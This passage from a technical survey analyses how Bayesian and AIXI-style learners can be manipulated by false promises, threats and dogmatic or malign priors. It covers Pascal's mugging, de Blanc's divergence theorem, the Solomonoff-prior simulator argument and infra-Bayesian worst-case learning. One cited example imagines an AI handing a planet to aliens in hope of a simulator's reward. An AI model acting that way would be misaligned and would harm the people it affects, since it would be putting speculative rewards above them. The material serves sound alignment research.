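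The mugger can get Pascal to accept by raising the offer far enough, but only if Pascal's trust falls more slowly than the offer grows. Robin Hanson suggested that trust might fall at least as fast as the offer grows, because very few people can be in a position to affect a huge number of others, so a claim to affect X people might deserve a probability of about 1/X. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects that the same rule would make it almost certain that nobody alive today can do anything about global warming, since a solution would affect billions or trillions of future people. A prior based on program length can't follow the rule, because it must give a reasonable weight to every hypothesis with a short description, including those with enormous rewards.

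Another reply is that the mugger might equally well reward those who refuse. Yudkowsky accepts that this works against Pascal's original wager, which involves infinite rewards and any number of possible gods. For finite rewards, the probabilities would have to cancel exactly, because even a tiny difference between them would dominate the decision when multiplied by an enormous number. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues Bostrom's dialogue. In it, a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes about his own expected utilities, and the two consider how far this would help him plan to avoid future muggings.

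*Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (De Blanc, 2009) proves that unbounded utility can cause a more basic problem, in which the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. The theorem assumes that the learner gives every computable environment a positive probability, and that a program can calculate a positive lower bound on each of these probabilities from the environment's description. It also assumes that utility depends on the whole infinite sequence of observations and is *computably unbounded*, meaning that a program can find, for any level of utility, a finite sequence of observations that guarantees at least that much.

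The proof relies on environments whose utility grows faster than their probability can shrink. Let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n computer programs outputs. B(n) exceeds any computable function for infinitely many n. For each n, de Blanc takes an environment that reproduces everything the learner has observed and then guarantees a utility of at least B(n). The probabilities of these environments have computable lower bounds, so for infinitely many n, the probability multiplied by the utility is at least 1. The expected utility therefore includes infinitely many terms of at least 1, and the sum doesn't converge.

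These environments produce the same observations whatever the learner does, so they add the same infinite amount to the expected utility of paying and of refusing. The mugger's offer doesn't make paying the better choice for such a learner, because the expected utilities no longer rank the policies. De Blanc calls the assumption that utility depends only on observations perhaps the most questionable in his paper. This assumption is like supposing that people care about their perception of their family rather than about their family.

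If rewards are bounded and the discount weights have a finite sum, the theorem doesn't apply and every policy has a finite expected value. No promise can be worth more than about g·H, where g is the largest possible gain per turn and H is the effective horizon. The learner therefore refuses to pay c for one turn if its trust is below c/(g·H). With g = 10c, Pascal would need an effective horizon of at least 10¹⁵ turns to accept the mugger's offer at the probability Pascal stated.

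*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects to a fixed limit on total utility because an immortal agent might one day reach the limit and have no reason to do anything more. Limiting the reward per turn avoids this, since the agent can always earn more on a later turn. But a designer still has to choose the limit, and the higher it is, the less a learner has to trust a promise of permanent reward for the promise to work. Limiting the reward also doesn't protect against the doubling promises, where the gain was only ten times the loss and the learner's trust was one half.

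### Whether AIXI escapes any finite mugging

AIXI has bounded rewards, so one might expect it to eventually learn to resist any finite mugging. A promise of a larger reward would take longer to discredit, but each time the reward failed to arrive, AIXI would give less weight to the hypotheses that predicted it.

Hutter's theorem on self-optimizing policies doesn't prove this, because it applies only to classes of environments that have such policies, and Hutter notes that some classes have none. AIXI's class of all computable environments has none because it contains both heaven-and-hell worlds. Lattimore and Hutter also cite Laurent Orseau's proof that no Bayesian learner with a fixed prior plays optimally in every computable environment, even on average in the long run. Orseau argues that AIXI eventually stops exploring. This may stop it from paying a liar, but it can also make it miss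 a real reward.

The bound on broken promises gives better support for the claim. If the true environment is deterministic, never delivers the promised reward and has a shortest program of K bits, AIXI gives it a prior weight of about 2⁻ᴷ. The number of false promises AIXI can act on is therefore finite. But for permanent rewards, the bound on that number is about K·ln 2·g·H/c. With K = 100 and g = 10c, this comes to 693 effective horizons. AIXI might stop much earlier, but a guarantee that it will stop within 693 horizons is useless when only 5% of its discounted life remains after three.

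If rewards were unbounded, even this kind of guarantee would be impossible. De Blanc's theorem holds after any finite history, because the environments in his proof agree with everything the learner has already observed. The expected utilities would therefore remain infinite or undefined no matter how many broken promises the learner had seen.

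## Threats and promises that are never put to the test

A learner that has complied in return for a promise finds out whether the sender kept it when the promise falls due. Every limit described so far on how long a learner goes on believing false promises depends on that evidence. A learner that obeys a threat gets no such evidence, just as a walker who turns back at every sign warning of landmines never learns whether there are any mines.

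### A prior that punishes disobedience

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs a prior that makes a Bayes-optimal learner follow almost any chosen policy. The construction starts with an ordinary full-support prior over the computable environments and a computable policy. It then gives each environment a twin that behaves identically as long as the learner follows the policy. The first time the learner deviates, the twin's reward drops permanently to 0, the lowest value on a scale from 0 to 1.

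The *dogmatic prior* gives most of its weight to the twins and a little to every ordinary environment, so it still has full support. According to the theorem, a learner that has followed the policy so far will continue to follow it as long as it expects more than ε from doing so. ε can be any positive number, however small, and it determines the weights. In Leike's later version of the proof, the ordinary environments have a total weight of ε and the twins have a total weight of 1 − ε.

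The proof is short. While the learner follows the policy, an environment and its twin give the same probability to every observation, so Bayes' rule multiplies both weights by the same factor. The twins therefore keep a total weight of 1 − ε. Following the policy earns the same in both groups, and by assumption this is more than ε. Deviating earns 0 in the twins and at most 1 in the ordinary environments, so it is worth at most

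(1 − ε) × 0 + ε × 1 = ε.

The learner updates on everything it sees and may find out a good deal about which pair of twin environments it is in. But nothing it sees favours one twin over the other, because only disobeying could reveal the difference, and the learner never considers that worthwhile.

### A bird that stays on the poorer lever

Suppose the bird with two levers has always used Lever 1 and knows that it gives seeds 30% of the time. Lever 2 in fact gives seeds 90% of the time. The bird assigns this a probability of 0.2, and assigns the other 0.8 to the hypothesis that stepping on Lever 2 even once will stop all food forever.

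Staying on Lever 1 is worth 0.3 per turn. Switching is worth 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, so the bird stays. A million turns later the probabilities are still 0.2 and 0.8, and the bird makes the same choice. Other probabilities give the following results.

| Probability that Lever 2 stops all food | Expected value of switching | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.45 | switch |
| 0.70 | 0.27 | stay |
| 0.80 | 0.18 | stay |
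| 0.99 | 0.009 | stay |

The bird stays if this probability is above two thirds, so the prior doesn't have to be extreme. Whatever the discount factor γ is, the bird's regret is 0.6, on a scale where the largest possible reward is 1. The doubling promises led to a regret of only 7% to 9% of the scale.

The theorems about learnable classes don't rule this out, because the bird's class contains a trap. The bird's regret is 0.6 if it never tries Lever 2 and the lever is harmless, and 0.3 if it tries the lever and the lever is fatal, so no policy has low regret in both cases.

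The middle column of the table also gives the lowest reward from Lever 1 that keeps the bird there. If Lever 1 gave less than 0.18, a bird that assigns the threat a probability of 0.8 would have too little to lose. It would try Lever 2, and the first seeds from it would refute the threat. So to keep the learner on a bad policy, this environment has to keep giving it some reward, whereas the always-lying environment got compliance without giving any. The reward can be tiny if the learner is nearly certain of the threat.

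Leike and Hutter give an example in which the learner earns 1 for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can hold it to a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing at random. The prior can't do this to a learner that cares only about the current turn. Leike and Hutter remark that such a learner is too hedonistic for any threat of hell to deter it. It soon learns on which turns the policy is about to be wrong, and on those turns it expects no reward from obeying, so it has nothing to lose by changing its prediction.

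The punishment doesn't have to last for ever either. Suppose the bird thinks that stepping on Lever 2 will stop all food for L turns, after which the lever will pay 90% of the time. With the same probability of 0.8, it refuses to try if

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.9γᴸ < 0.3,

which means that γᴸ is below one sixth. For γ = 0.99, a punishment of 179 turns is long enough. For γ = 0.999, it takes 1,791 turns, so a more patient bird would accept the shorter punishment in order to find out. This fits an exception that Leike and Hutter point out. In the class of ergodic Markov environments, where no mistake is permanent, a Bayes-optimal learner does come to play optimally if its effective horizon grows without limit. Leike adds that if the horizon stays bounded, a dogmatic prior can lock the learner in even there.

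*AIXIjs* (2017), a thesis about software that runs small approximations of AIXI, describes a test of such a prior. Normally, the learner moves around a 10 × 10 maze, losing 1 point per step until it finds a dispenser that gives 100 points three times in four. With the dogmatic prior, the learner considers it highly likely that the squares next to its starting corner are traps where it would lose 5 points per turn forever. It loses only 1 point per turn by waiting in the corner, so it stays there for the whole run and never earns a positive reward, even though the maze contains no traps.

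This confirms the theorem but doesn't test how strong the belief has to be. A far-sighted learner that expected to reach the dispenser soon after leaving the corner would stay only if it were about 95% sure of the traps, because the dispenser gives 75 points per turn on average. The learners in the thesis usually plan six turns ahead, so a distant dispenser has little effect on their choices, and a weaker belief may be enough to keep them in the corner.

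### Obedience with and without a signal

The bird receives no message, and its prior alone keeps it on Lever 1. This is not manipulation by the definition used so far, because no signal from the environment causes the bird to choose the worse lever. In the Morse-code example, the prior made the learner gullible, but the environment still had to send a new message after every broken promise.

A dogmatic prior can also make a learner obey messages. The policy in the theorem could be "do whatever the latest message says". A learner with that prior obeys every message as long as it expects more than ε from doing so, and the sender can direct it without offering a reward.

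Such a prior doesn't have to give threats much weight at the start either. As in the Morse-code example, a message can rule out nearly every hypothesis that didn't predict it. The learner's choice then depends on how the remaining weight is divided between real threats and bluffs, and obeying doesn't change this division. If a message tells the bird to stay on Lever 1 or lose all food, and more than two thirds of the remaining weight is on real threats, the bird stays. Including the bluffing environment in the prior doesn't help the way including the always-lying environment did, because a learner that obeys a threat never finds out whether it was real.

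### Accurate about its own path

A learner in this position still predicts its own future well. Leike and Hutter cite Hutter's earlier proof of what they call *on-policy convergence*. If the true environment is in the learner's class, the reward the learner expects from its own policy converges, with probability 1, to the reward the policy actually earns. The result doesn't cover policies the learner doesn't follow. The bird correctly expects to get seeds 30% of the time. It is wrong only about Lever 2, and checking its past forecasts wouldn't reveal the mistake.

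The learner that kept trusting false promises mispredicted the results of its own actions every time it complied. On-policy convergence didn't protect it, because the class of environments it considered didn't include the one in which every promise is false.

Orseau's proof that Bayes-optimal learners eventually stop exploring uses on-policy convergence. In Leike's account of the argument, one environment has a safe action that earns 1/2 on every turn and an exploratory action that sends the learner through a long stretch without reward, then back to the start. The stretch gets longer with time, so a learner that enters on turn t comes out with only 1/t of the discount weight it had on entering. For γ = 0.99, the stretch lasts about 460 turns for a learner that enters on turn 100 and about 690 for one that enters on turn 1,000.

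Suppose the learner kept exploring forever. The true value of its policy at the moments when it explores would approach 0, and by on-policy convergence its own estimate would approach 0 too. But this environment is deterministic, so while it remains true, the environment's posterior weight never falls below its prior weight w. The learner could earn 1/2 per turn there by playing safe, so it must always estimate its best policy to be worth at least w/2. This contradicts the estimate approaching 0, so after some turn t₀ the learner never explores again.

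If the environment changed after t₀ so that exploring led to a reward of 1 on every turn, the learner's observations would stay the same. It would keep playing safe and earn 1/2 per turn forever, half of what it could have earned. Orseau calls this the *good enough effect*, because the learner's expected gain from exploring no longer outweighs the loss. The effect applies to every Bayes-optimal learner whose class includes all computable environments, so it doesn't depend on a dogmatic prior.

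Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, ran approximate Bayesian learners with a uniform prior in the 10 × 10 maze. On average over 50 runs, the learners effectively stopped exploring after about 150 turns. In a 20 × 20 maze, one learner settled at a poor dispenser and never found a better one elsewhere. This looks like the good enough effect but is weak evidence for it, because the learners planned only a few turns ahead, by sampling possible futures, and poor planning may explain some of the failure to explore.

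### Death on and off the path

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) apply the same distinction to a learner's beliefs about its own death. AIXI's class includes environments in which the probabilities of all possible next observations add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the chance that the learner dies, meaning that it receives no more observations and takes no more actions.

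"Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying on the next turn goes to zero along the path it actually takes, even if the true chance does not. Suppose the environment kills the learner with probability 1% per turn, and the learner starts at odds of 99 to 1 in favour of this over an otherwise identical safe environment. Each turn it survives multiplies those odds by 0.99, and it can't learn from the only evidence that would raise them, its own death. After 457 turns the odds are about even. After 1,000 turns the learner gives the dangerous environment a probability of only 0.4%, though its chance of dying on the next turn is still 1%.

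The learner may continue to expect death from actions it never takes. In their example, one action is safe and the other is a jump off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so it never gets evidence for an otherwise identical environment in which jumping does no harm. It comes to expect to go on living, but it may still believe that it would die if it jumped. That belief is true and the bird's belief about Lever 2 is false, but both learners have the same kind of evidence, and neither can tell from its own history whether its belief is true.

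How death affects behaviour also depends on the range of the rewards. Adding a constant to every reward normally makes no difference to behaviour, but it can here, because no rewards follow death and its value stays at 0. Martin and colleagues show that a learner that knows its environment avoids certain death if rewards lie between 0 and 1, and seeks it if all rewards are negative. A threat of death therefore works only on a learner that expects positive total reward from staying alive.

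### What is left of optimality

Leike and Hutter describe a second bad prior, the *indifference prior*, which gives a learner no reason to choose one action over another. It is designed for a learner that counts only the rewards from its first m turns. Suppose that on each turn a hidden coin toss decides whether pressing "left" counts as left or right, and the learner never observes the result of any toss. Every sequence of presses then has the same expected reward. The prior makes the learner's actions equivalent in this way for all m turns, so every policy is Bayes-optimal, and the learner's behavior depends only on how it breaks ties. A longer lifetime would require a different prior.

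*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes the dogmatic prior as a notable counterexample to researchers' conjecture that AIXI would almost surely come to play optimally in any computable environment. The prior also disproves weaker claims. AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in one, but so is every other policy. This is because, for any two policies that differ, some computable environment reproduces the history up to the point where they first act differently, then gives the first policy a reward of 1 forever and the second nothing.

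Another way to judge a policy is by its average reward across all computable environments, weighted by a prior. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed this as a measure of intelligence, and AIXI gets the highest score if the measure uses AIXI's own prior. If the measure uses a different prior, the same AIXI can score close to the lowest possible value. Some priors also give nearly the highest score to a policy of doing nothing. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI has no remaining non-trivial optimality result that holds regardless of the prior.

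Leike and Hutter find only one optimality criterion that is neither trivial nor impossible to meet: playing optimally on average in the long run. AIXI fails it, but some learners with added bursts of exploration meet it. Leike and Hutter doubt that it is a good criterion. A learner can meet it by walking into a trap, because the best policy inside the trap may be easy to find even though the rewards are terrible. A learner that explores enough to meet it must also take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

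### Forcing the learner to explore

A designer could try to remove a dogmatic belief by overriding the learner's choices for a while. If a trainer puts the bird on Lever 2 and seeds fall, the bird learns at once that the threat was false and will use Lever 2 from then on. In support of this approach, Leike proves that although a Bayesian learner may not explore enough by itself, it can learn to act optimally from the history of another policy that does.

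It is hard to know when to stop. Leike considers a learner that gathers information until some turn and then switches to earning reward. It should switch once its own policy is close to the best one, but checking this requires knowing the true environment. A trainer has the same problem, and some hypotheses make no distinctive predictions until training ends. Suppose the bird gives a probability of 0.2 to Lever 2 being harmless, 0.3 to its being fatal from the start, and 0.5 to its becoming fatal when the trainer leaves. Training rules out the second hypothesis and leaves the other two at 0.29 and 0.71. Switching to Lever 2 is then worth 0.26, less than the 0.3 that Lever 1 is worth, so the bird goes back to Lever 1 once the trainer leaves. More training wouldn't help, since both remaining hypotheses predict that Lever 2 is safe while the trainer is there.

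Exploration can also be fatal. If each forced exploratory action has a one in 1,000 chance of destroying the learner, it has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 of them. A learner that must eventually try everything will eventually take a fatal action if one is available. Lowering the exploration rate only delays this, unless the rate falls fast enough that the learner never tries some actions.

How much a learner should explore therefore depends on how likely the dangers are, which it has to estimate from its prior. If the bird's 0.8 is a fair estimate, the bird is right to leave Lever 2 alone. A learner with a well-founded prior would already explore as much as it should, and forcing it to explore more would only expose it to dangers it had good reason to avoid. A bad prior can also make a learner explore too much, for instance by assigning a high probability to a vast reward for some destructive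 experiment. Forced exploration is most useful where mistakes are recoverable, as in a video game that restarts after every loss.

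## Whether a preference for simple hypotheses protects the learner

The Morse-code example needs a contrived prior, so a more natural one might protect the learner. Ray Solomonoff proposed the best-known candidate in the 1960s, a prior that favours hypotheses with short programs. AIXI's prior extends his idea to learners that act.

The *Solomonoff prior* assigns each string of bits the probability that a random program's output begins with that string. The program is in a fixed programming language, and a fair coin toss determines each of its bits, so any particular program of n bits comes up with probability 2⁻ⁿ. A hypothesis whose shortest program has K bits therefore gets a weight of about 2⁻ᴷ. If the learner acts as well as predicts, the programs also take its actions as input.

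### Promises and their opposites

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives two reasons why a learner that prefers simple hypotheses might resist the Morse code messages. First, hypotheses under which the messages come true shouldn't start with much weight. Second, and more importantly, they shouldn't start with more weight than the opposite hypotheses, under which the learner is rewarded for ignoring the same messages. The opposite hypotheses therefore cancel the learner's reason to comply.

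The opposite hypothesis stops the learner from complying only if its weight is close to that of the honest hypothesis. Suppose complying takes one turn and loses 1 unit of reward, the promised reward is 10, and only these two hypotheses predict the message. The learner complies if the honest hypothesis is more probable than its opposite by more than 0.1, so the opposite needs at least 82% of the honest hypothesis's weight to prevent compliance. If the opposite requires a program 1 bit longer, it has only 50% of that weight. The probabilities are then 2/3 and 1/3, and the learner complies because the difference is 1/3. If the program is 10 bits longer, the difference is 0.998.

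Opposites give better protection against a series of false promises. When the learner complies and gets nothing, it can rule out the honest hypothesis but not the opposite one, which predicted that complying would bring no reward. In the doubling example, the hypothesis that the k-th promise is the first true one has weight 2⁻ᵏ, and we now add an opposite for each of these hypotheses. The results for γ = 0.999 are as follows.

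| Opposite hypotheses | Difference in probability at the 1st promise | Last promise accepted, at turn | Share of discounted life spent on Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally long | 0 | none | 0% |
| 1 bit longer | 0.167 | 2 | 0.3% |
| 10 bits longer | 0.499 | 512 | 64% |
| None | 0.500 | 1,024 | 87% |

When the opposites are 1 bit longer, the learner accepts two promises and then stops. The opposites of those two promises keep their weight but predict no further rewards, so they have the same effect as the always-lying environment. When the opposites are 10 bits longer, they start with so little weight that the learner wastes most of its life before they have much influence.

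### Whether the meaning of a message matters

A preference for simple hypotheses needn't favour the honest one, even though a human would read the Morse code as a request for Y and not X. A learner that starts from nothing knows neither Morse nor English. A code book that swaps the signs for X and Y is as long as the usual one, so a program that decodes the message with X and Y swapped needn't be longer than one that decodes it our way.

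Experience can break this tie if earlier messages in the usual code described the world accurately, because a hypothesis with a swapped code book then needs an extra clause to explain why the swap applies only to the new message. A program can also save space by writing down a rule once, printing it as a message and then applying it. A program that prints the rule but does the opposite must also reverse it, which takes at least a bit or so more. The meaning of a message therefore gives the honest hypothesis a slight advantage, and the table shows that a few bits can matter.

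A sender that always lies has a simpler program than either, because it only prints the messages. An honest sender's program must also read the learner's actions and deliver the reward, which might take r more bits, and it must specify which promise is the first true one. Together, the honest hypotheses then have at most about 2⁻ʳ times the weight of the lying one. If r is 4, the learner's trust is at most 1/17, and the learner refuses even the first short promise. Matolcsi's example needs the opposite order, with fairly high weight on honest senders and almost none on lying ones.

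A preference for simple hypotheses protects the learner well from a sender that has never delivered anything, but this protection can disappear once the sender has kept some promises. Every program that fits the history must then include a mechanism for delivering rewards. In the simplest such program the sender continues to keep its word, and a program in which it breaks only large promises needs an additional clause. The preference for simplicity therefore makes a sender with a good record more convincing. If the additional clause takes 10 bits, the learner assigns a probability of 1,024/1,025 to the sender keeping its first large promise.

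### Predicting bits that follow a rule

The closest theorem is about a learner that only predicts. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) considers a sequence in which each even bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd bits are arbitrary and perhaps uncomputable. A child would soon learn to predict the even bits, but Solomonoff's original guarantee doesn't cover them because it requires the whole sequence to come from a computable source. The same problem arises in classification, where the labels on a series of pictures may follow a simple rule even though no simple process generates the pictures.

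Matolcsi imagined that the odd bits might fool the predictor by encoding a Morse code message that a certain even bit will be an exception. If that exception didn't occur, the odd bits could then encode a message predicting another.

Lattimore and colleagues prove that this can't work for ever. If a computable rule predicts infinitely many bits of a sequence without error, the predictor's probability for the correct bit approaches 1 at those positions. The theorem applies to a normalised version of the Solomonoff prior. Some programs stop producing output, so the original probabilities for 0 and 1 sum to less than 1, and normalising rescales them to sum to 1. Without normalising, the probability of the correct bit need not approach 1, even for repeated bits, but the missing probability goes to the sequence ending, not to the wrong bit.

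The proof considers programs that print the actual history and then get a rule-governed bit wrong. Because the rule is computable, another program can run any of these and stop at the first bit that breaks the rule. Each of them therefore also describes a finite string, including where it ends. Changing the last bit of such a string barely changes the length of its description, so the wrong continuation has at most about as much weight as the descriptions of the correct string that also mark its end. Along any infinite sequence, the share of these descriptions in the weight of all programs whose output begins with the correct string shrinks toward zero.

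Roughly speaking, a program that treats every announced exception as true fails at the first false announcement. To survive, a program that predicts an exception must specify which announcement is true, and the total weight left for later announcements shrinks towards zero. Suppose half the weight is on there being no exceptions, and the kth announcement gets 1/(k(k + 1)) of the other half. After 99 false announcements, the probability that the next is true is about one in 10,000.

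The step about vanishing shares relied on an unpublished result. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) could not find a public proof, but a theorem in their paper, *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, implies the convergence by a different argument. They model prediction as a game between two players and prove that the sum of the squared errors on the rule-governed bits is finite. Their bound on this sum grows like k⁴4ᵏ for a rule with a k-bit program, but only like k³ log⁴ k for classification rules that run within a fixed time limit.

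Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that the plain sum of the errors has no upper limit for some computable rules, although in their example it grows a little more slowly than the logarithm of the sequence's length. Lattimore and colleagues had hoped that the sum might be at most proportional to the length of the rule's program. When the whole sequence is computable, the sum is at most about 0.69 times the program length, plus a constant.

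### Noisy bits

Lattimore and colleagues left open what happens when the rule gives only probabilities. For example, each even bit might be 0 with probability 0.9, independently of everything else, while the odd bits remain arbitrary. Matolcsi conjectures that the predictor's probabilities still approach the correct ones, but expects this to be hard to prove.

Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, proves that a predictor with a reflective oracle learns a rule that covers only some of the bits in a sequence, even if the other bits are arbitrary. A reflective oracle answers questions about machines that can themselves query it. The proof constructs a forecaster that uses the rule's probabilities where the rule applies and copies the predictor's forecasts everywhere else. The oracle makes this forecaster one of the predictor's hypotheses. The forecaster and the predictor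 make identical forecasts on the arbitrary bits, so only the bits covered by the rule affect the comparison between them. Since no hypothesis can outperform the predictor by more than an amount set by the length of the hypothesis's description, the predictor's forecasts on those bits must approach the rule's.

The same proof doesn't work for the ordinary Solomonoff predictor, because the hypotheses in its class can't compute its forecasts and so can't copy them. Kusum says the question is still open for that predictor.

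Her theorem also bounds the expected number of forecasts that are wrong by more than ε. The bound is D·ln 2/(2ε²), where D is the rule's description length in bits plus a constant. For D = 100 and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 3,466 forecasts.

### Why an agent is harder to protect

A predictor can treat a probability of one in 10,000 as practically zero, but an agent can't if the reward is large enough. Suppose each announcement now promises a permanent gain of 10 per turn in return for one turn of Y. A learner with an effective horizon of 10,000 turns chooses Y if its trust is above one in 100,000. After 99 false announcements its trust is still about ten times that threshold, and it keeps choosing Y until it has done so about 315 times in all. These turns take up only 3% of its discounted life, so this particular prior protects it fairly well.

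The bound on bad forecasts wouldn't guarantee such a good result, even if it carried over to agents. The agent's forecasts must be accurate to within c/(g·H), where c is the cost of paying and g the gain per turn. With D = 100 and g = 10c, the bound allows about 3,500H² bad forecasts, far more than the learner makes in its effective lifetime. Agents also get less feedback than predictors, because they see only what follows the actions they take.

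The question is also hard to state. The Solomonoff prior for agents includes environments with traps, so its class of environments isn't learnable and a low-regret guarantee is impossible. Matolcsi says that one would first have to restrict the prior to programs without traps, and that he hasn't thought deeply about which restriction would be natural. No general test can identify trap-free programs, since a program might run a long calculation and spring a trap only if the calculation ever finishes.

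One could instead use Matolcsi's learnable class of environments with finitely many hidden states, but such environments can't track deadlines that double forever. The sender of these promises would again be outside the class, so the learner would have to rely on hypotheses that resemble the sender for a while.

Matolcsi remains "genuinely unsure" whether an agent with a suitably restricted Solomonoff prior would learn to always play X in every oblivious environment. He takes the theorem about selected bits as a sign that it would, but thinks the possibility of large future rewards might make a big difference.

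### The choice of programming language

The length of the shortest program for a hypothesis depends on the programming language, a dependence left out of the argument so far. A program in any general-purpose language can include a translator for another, so switching languages changes this length by at most a constant.

Changing the programming language used to measure simplicity changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant, which does little harm to prediction. Leike and Hutter explain that the number of wrong predictions on a computable sequence is at most proportional to the length of the shortest program that generates it, so a different language adds only a fixed number of errors. They show that AIXI has no similar guarantee, because some languages produce the dogmatic prior, under which AIXI may never correct its behaviour.

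The choice of programming language can also make the learner gullible. Suppose programs that begin with twenty 0s run the rest of their code in an ordinary language, and all other programs produce the doubling promises, with a probability of 2⁻ᵏ that the k-th promise is the first true one. Every ordinary program still works with 20 bits added, so this is a general-purpose language. But the always-lying environment now has a prior weight of at most 2⁻²⁰. A learner with γ = 0.999 spends 87% of its discounted life on Y, as it did when that weight was set by hand. The contrived prior is therefore a Solomonoff prior for this specially built language.

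Excluding such languages requires a standard for which languages are natural. Leike and Hutter call the language behind their indifference prior unnatural because it has no programs shorter than the learner's lifetime, but they say the search for the right reference machine has no answer in sight. Even between two sensible languages, a translator may be hundreds of bits long. In the table of opposites, a difference of 10 bits raised the wasted share of the learner's life from zero to 64%.

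### Simulators who might pay the learner

A prior over all programs also includes hypotheses in which somebody else is running the learner's world. Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that the inhabitants of simple universes could exploit this to influence anyone who uses the Solomonoff prior. Xu summarizes the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. A very short program can specify a universe. Conway's Game of Life, for instance, can produce very rich patterns from a few simple rules. Agents with preferences may develop in some of these universes and work out that others elsewhere use the Solomonoff prior to make decisions. They could then reproduce the data that such a user has seen, so that their universe becomes one of the user's surviving hypotheses. By changing the data that comes next, they could influence the user's decision.

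The simulators would have to choose their targets. *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* describes sampling civilizations that use Solomonoff induction and finding out which data those civilizations apply it to. The simulators would then favour targets whose version of the prior gives the simulators' universe a high probability and whose predictions they would gain most from corrupting.

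The simulators' hypothesis could have a shorter program than the truth. A program for the true world must specify the laws of physics and then pick out the learner's data from everything else in the universe, which may take many bits. If the program for the simulators' hypothesis produces the same data with 20 fewer bits, the odds are about a million to one in its favour. More data wouldn't change these odds as long as the simulators copy the data exactly, just as a longer Morse message couldn't distinguish a true promise from a false one.

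An agent may respond to such simulators without receiving any message from them. *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* describes an AI that hands a planet over to aliens because it thinks giving in to their demands may bring a "supernatural reward" from simulators. A farmer on the planet objects that nobody would simulate his life in such detail just to influence the AI. The AI and the farmer may reasonably assign very different probabilities to being in such a simulation.

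Even an improbable simulation could affect an agent's decisions. If a learner has an effective horizon of a million turns, a trust of one in 10 million is enough to justify giving up some reward for one turn in exchange for ten times that amount on each later turn. A simulation hypothesis could therefore be 23 bits longer than the true one and still determine what the learner does, if no other hypothesis offset its effect.

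There is little reason to expect that simulators who reward one action would be cancelled out by others who reward the opposite. Swapping the entries in a code book leaves its length unchanged, but the inhabitants of simple universes might mostly want similar things. *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* proposes the name *metacosmology* for the study of which simple laws produce intelligent life, what those minds want and what resources they have. Kosoy, an originator of infra-Bayesianism, says that the risk from potential simulators depends on how much a superintelligent AI knows about these questions. People who study them would also need to commit in advance to refusing blackmail.

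Kosoy suggests that such knowledge might help design an "atheist prior" that excludes simulation hypotheses, but warns that this could be very difficult. One obstacle is that a designer can't simply exclude every program that runs an inhabited universe, because a program for the real world also runs one.

One objection is that the simulators couldn't carry out the plan. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* points out that the Solomonoff prior is uncomputable, so agents inside a program can't use it or simulate anyone who does. They might study a computable approximation, but the paper replies that the original claim was about the exact prior, and someone would have to show that influence over the approximation carries over to it. This is a serious gap in the argument about ideal predictors. It matters less for a learner that can be run, since that learner would use an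 approximation too. But such a learner has limited computing power, so it may be unable to consider hypotheses that require it to run a whole universe.

Critics also point out that the simulators don't know which part of their universe, if any, a program will read as its output, so their guesses may be no better than chance. Defenders reply that the simulators need not guess at random and would use a better strategy if they could find one, such as concentrating on data that people use for important decisions. The argument depends on how many bits this would save, which neither side has estimated.

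The learner can at least test some of these imagined promises. If it does what the simulators would want and no reward arrives, it can rule out the simulators who would have rewarded it by then. Those who would reward it ten horizons later remain possible, but discounting cuts the value of their reward by a factor of about 22,000. The learner could still waste much of its life on promises with delays between these extremes, because the bound on broken promises is as weak here as for any other permanent reward.

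## Learners designed to resist

A designer who cannot find a prior that resists false promises can instead change the learner's hypotheses or how it acts on them. Of the designs that do this, only infra-Bayesianism has a literature that discusses false promises. The others address different problems, but their rules still determine how such a learner would respond to a false promise.

### Partial laws and the worst case

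The hypotheses of an infra-Bayesian learner are *laws*. A law gives a set of probability distributions for the next observation, rather than the single distribution an ordinary hypothesis gives. The environment may follow any distribution in the set and switch between them from turn to turn. The set must be closed and convex, meaning it contains its own boundary and every mixture of its members. An ordinary environment is the special case in which every set has one member.

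Under a law in one of Matolcsi's examples, observation 1 has a probability between 17% and 31% if the learner plays X, and observations 2 and 3 are equally likely if it plays Y. The law doesn't limit how likely observation 1 is after Y, so a learner that knows the law should play X if observation 1 brings a much larger loss than the others.

A learner that is part of the world it is trying to predict can still hold the law that hot stoves burn, because a law can be true without being a complete model of the world. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Kosoy described such a learner's situation as closely related to non-realizability.

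The learner judges a policy π under a law Θ by the worst case that the law allows:

E(π, Θ) = the highest expected discounted loss of π in any environment that obeys Θ.

Its regret against the law is

R(π, Θ) = E(π, Θ) − the lowest E(π′, Θ) that any policy π′ achieves.

We can think of the worst case as the choice of an adversary, which the literature calls Murphy. Murphy knows the learner's whole policy and has to obey only the law. It may therefore cause little harm for a while if this teaches the learner a lesson that Murphy can exploit later.

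The learner also has a prior over laws, and the infra-Bayes-optimal policy minimizes the average of these worst-case losses, weighted by that prior. The learner therefore assumes the worst only about what a law leaves open. If one law caps the probability of a disaster at a low value, the learner can learn that law and stop preparing for the disaster.

Learnability is defined as before, but with regret against each law instead of regret in each environment. An *infra-bandit* is a law in which the set of distributions depends only on the action just taken, and every class of infra-bandits is learnable. For a finite class, the learner can play the action with the lowest average loss so far and try the others less and less often. Suppose the law guarantees that some action loses at most 3 per turn on average. The adversary can tempt the learner away from this action only by making another one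 look better, which requires the other action to actually lose less than about 3 on average.

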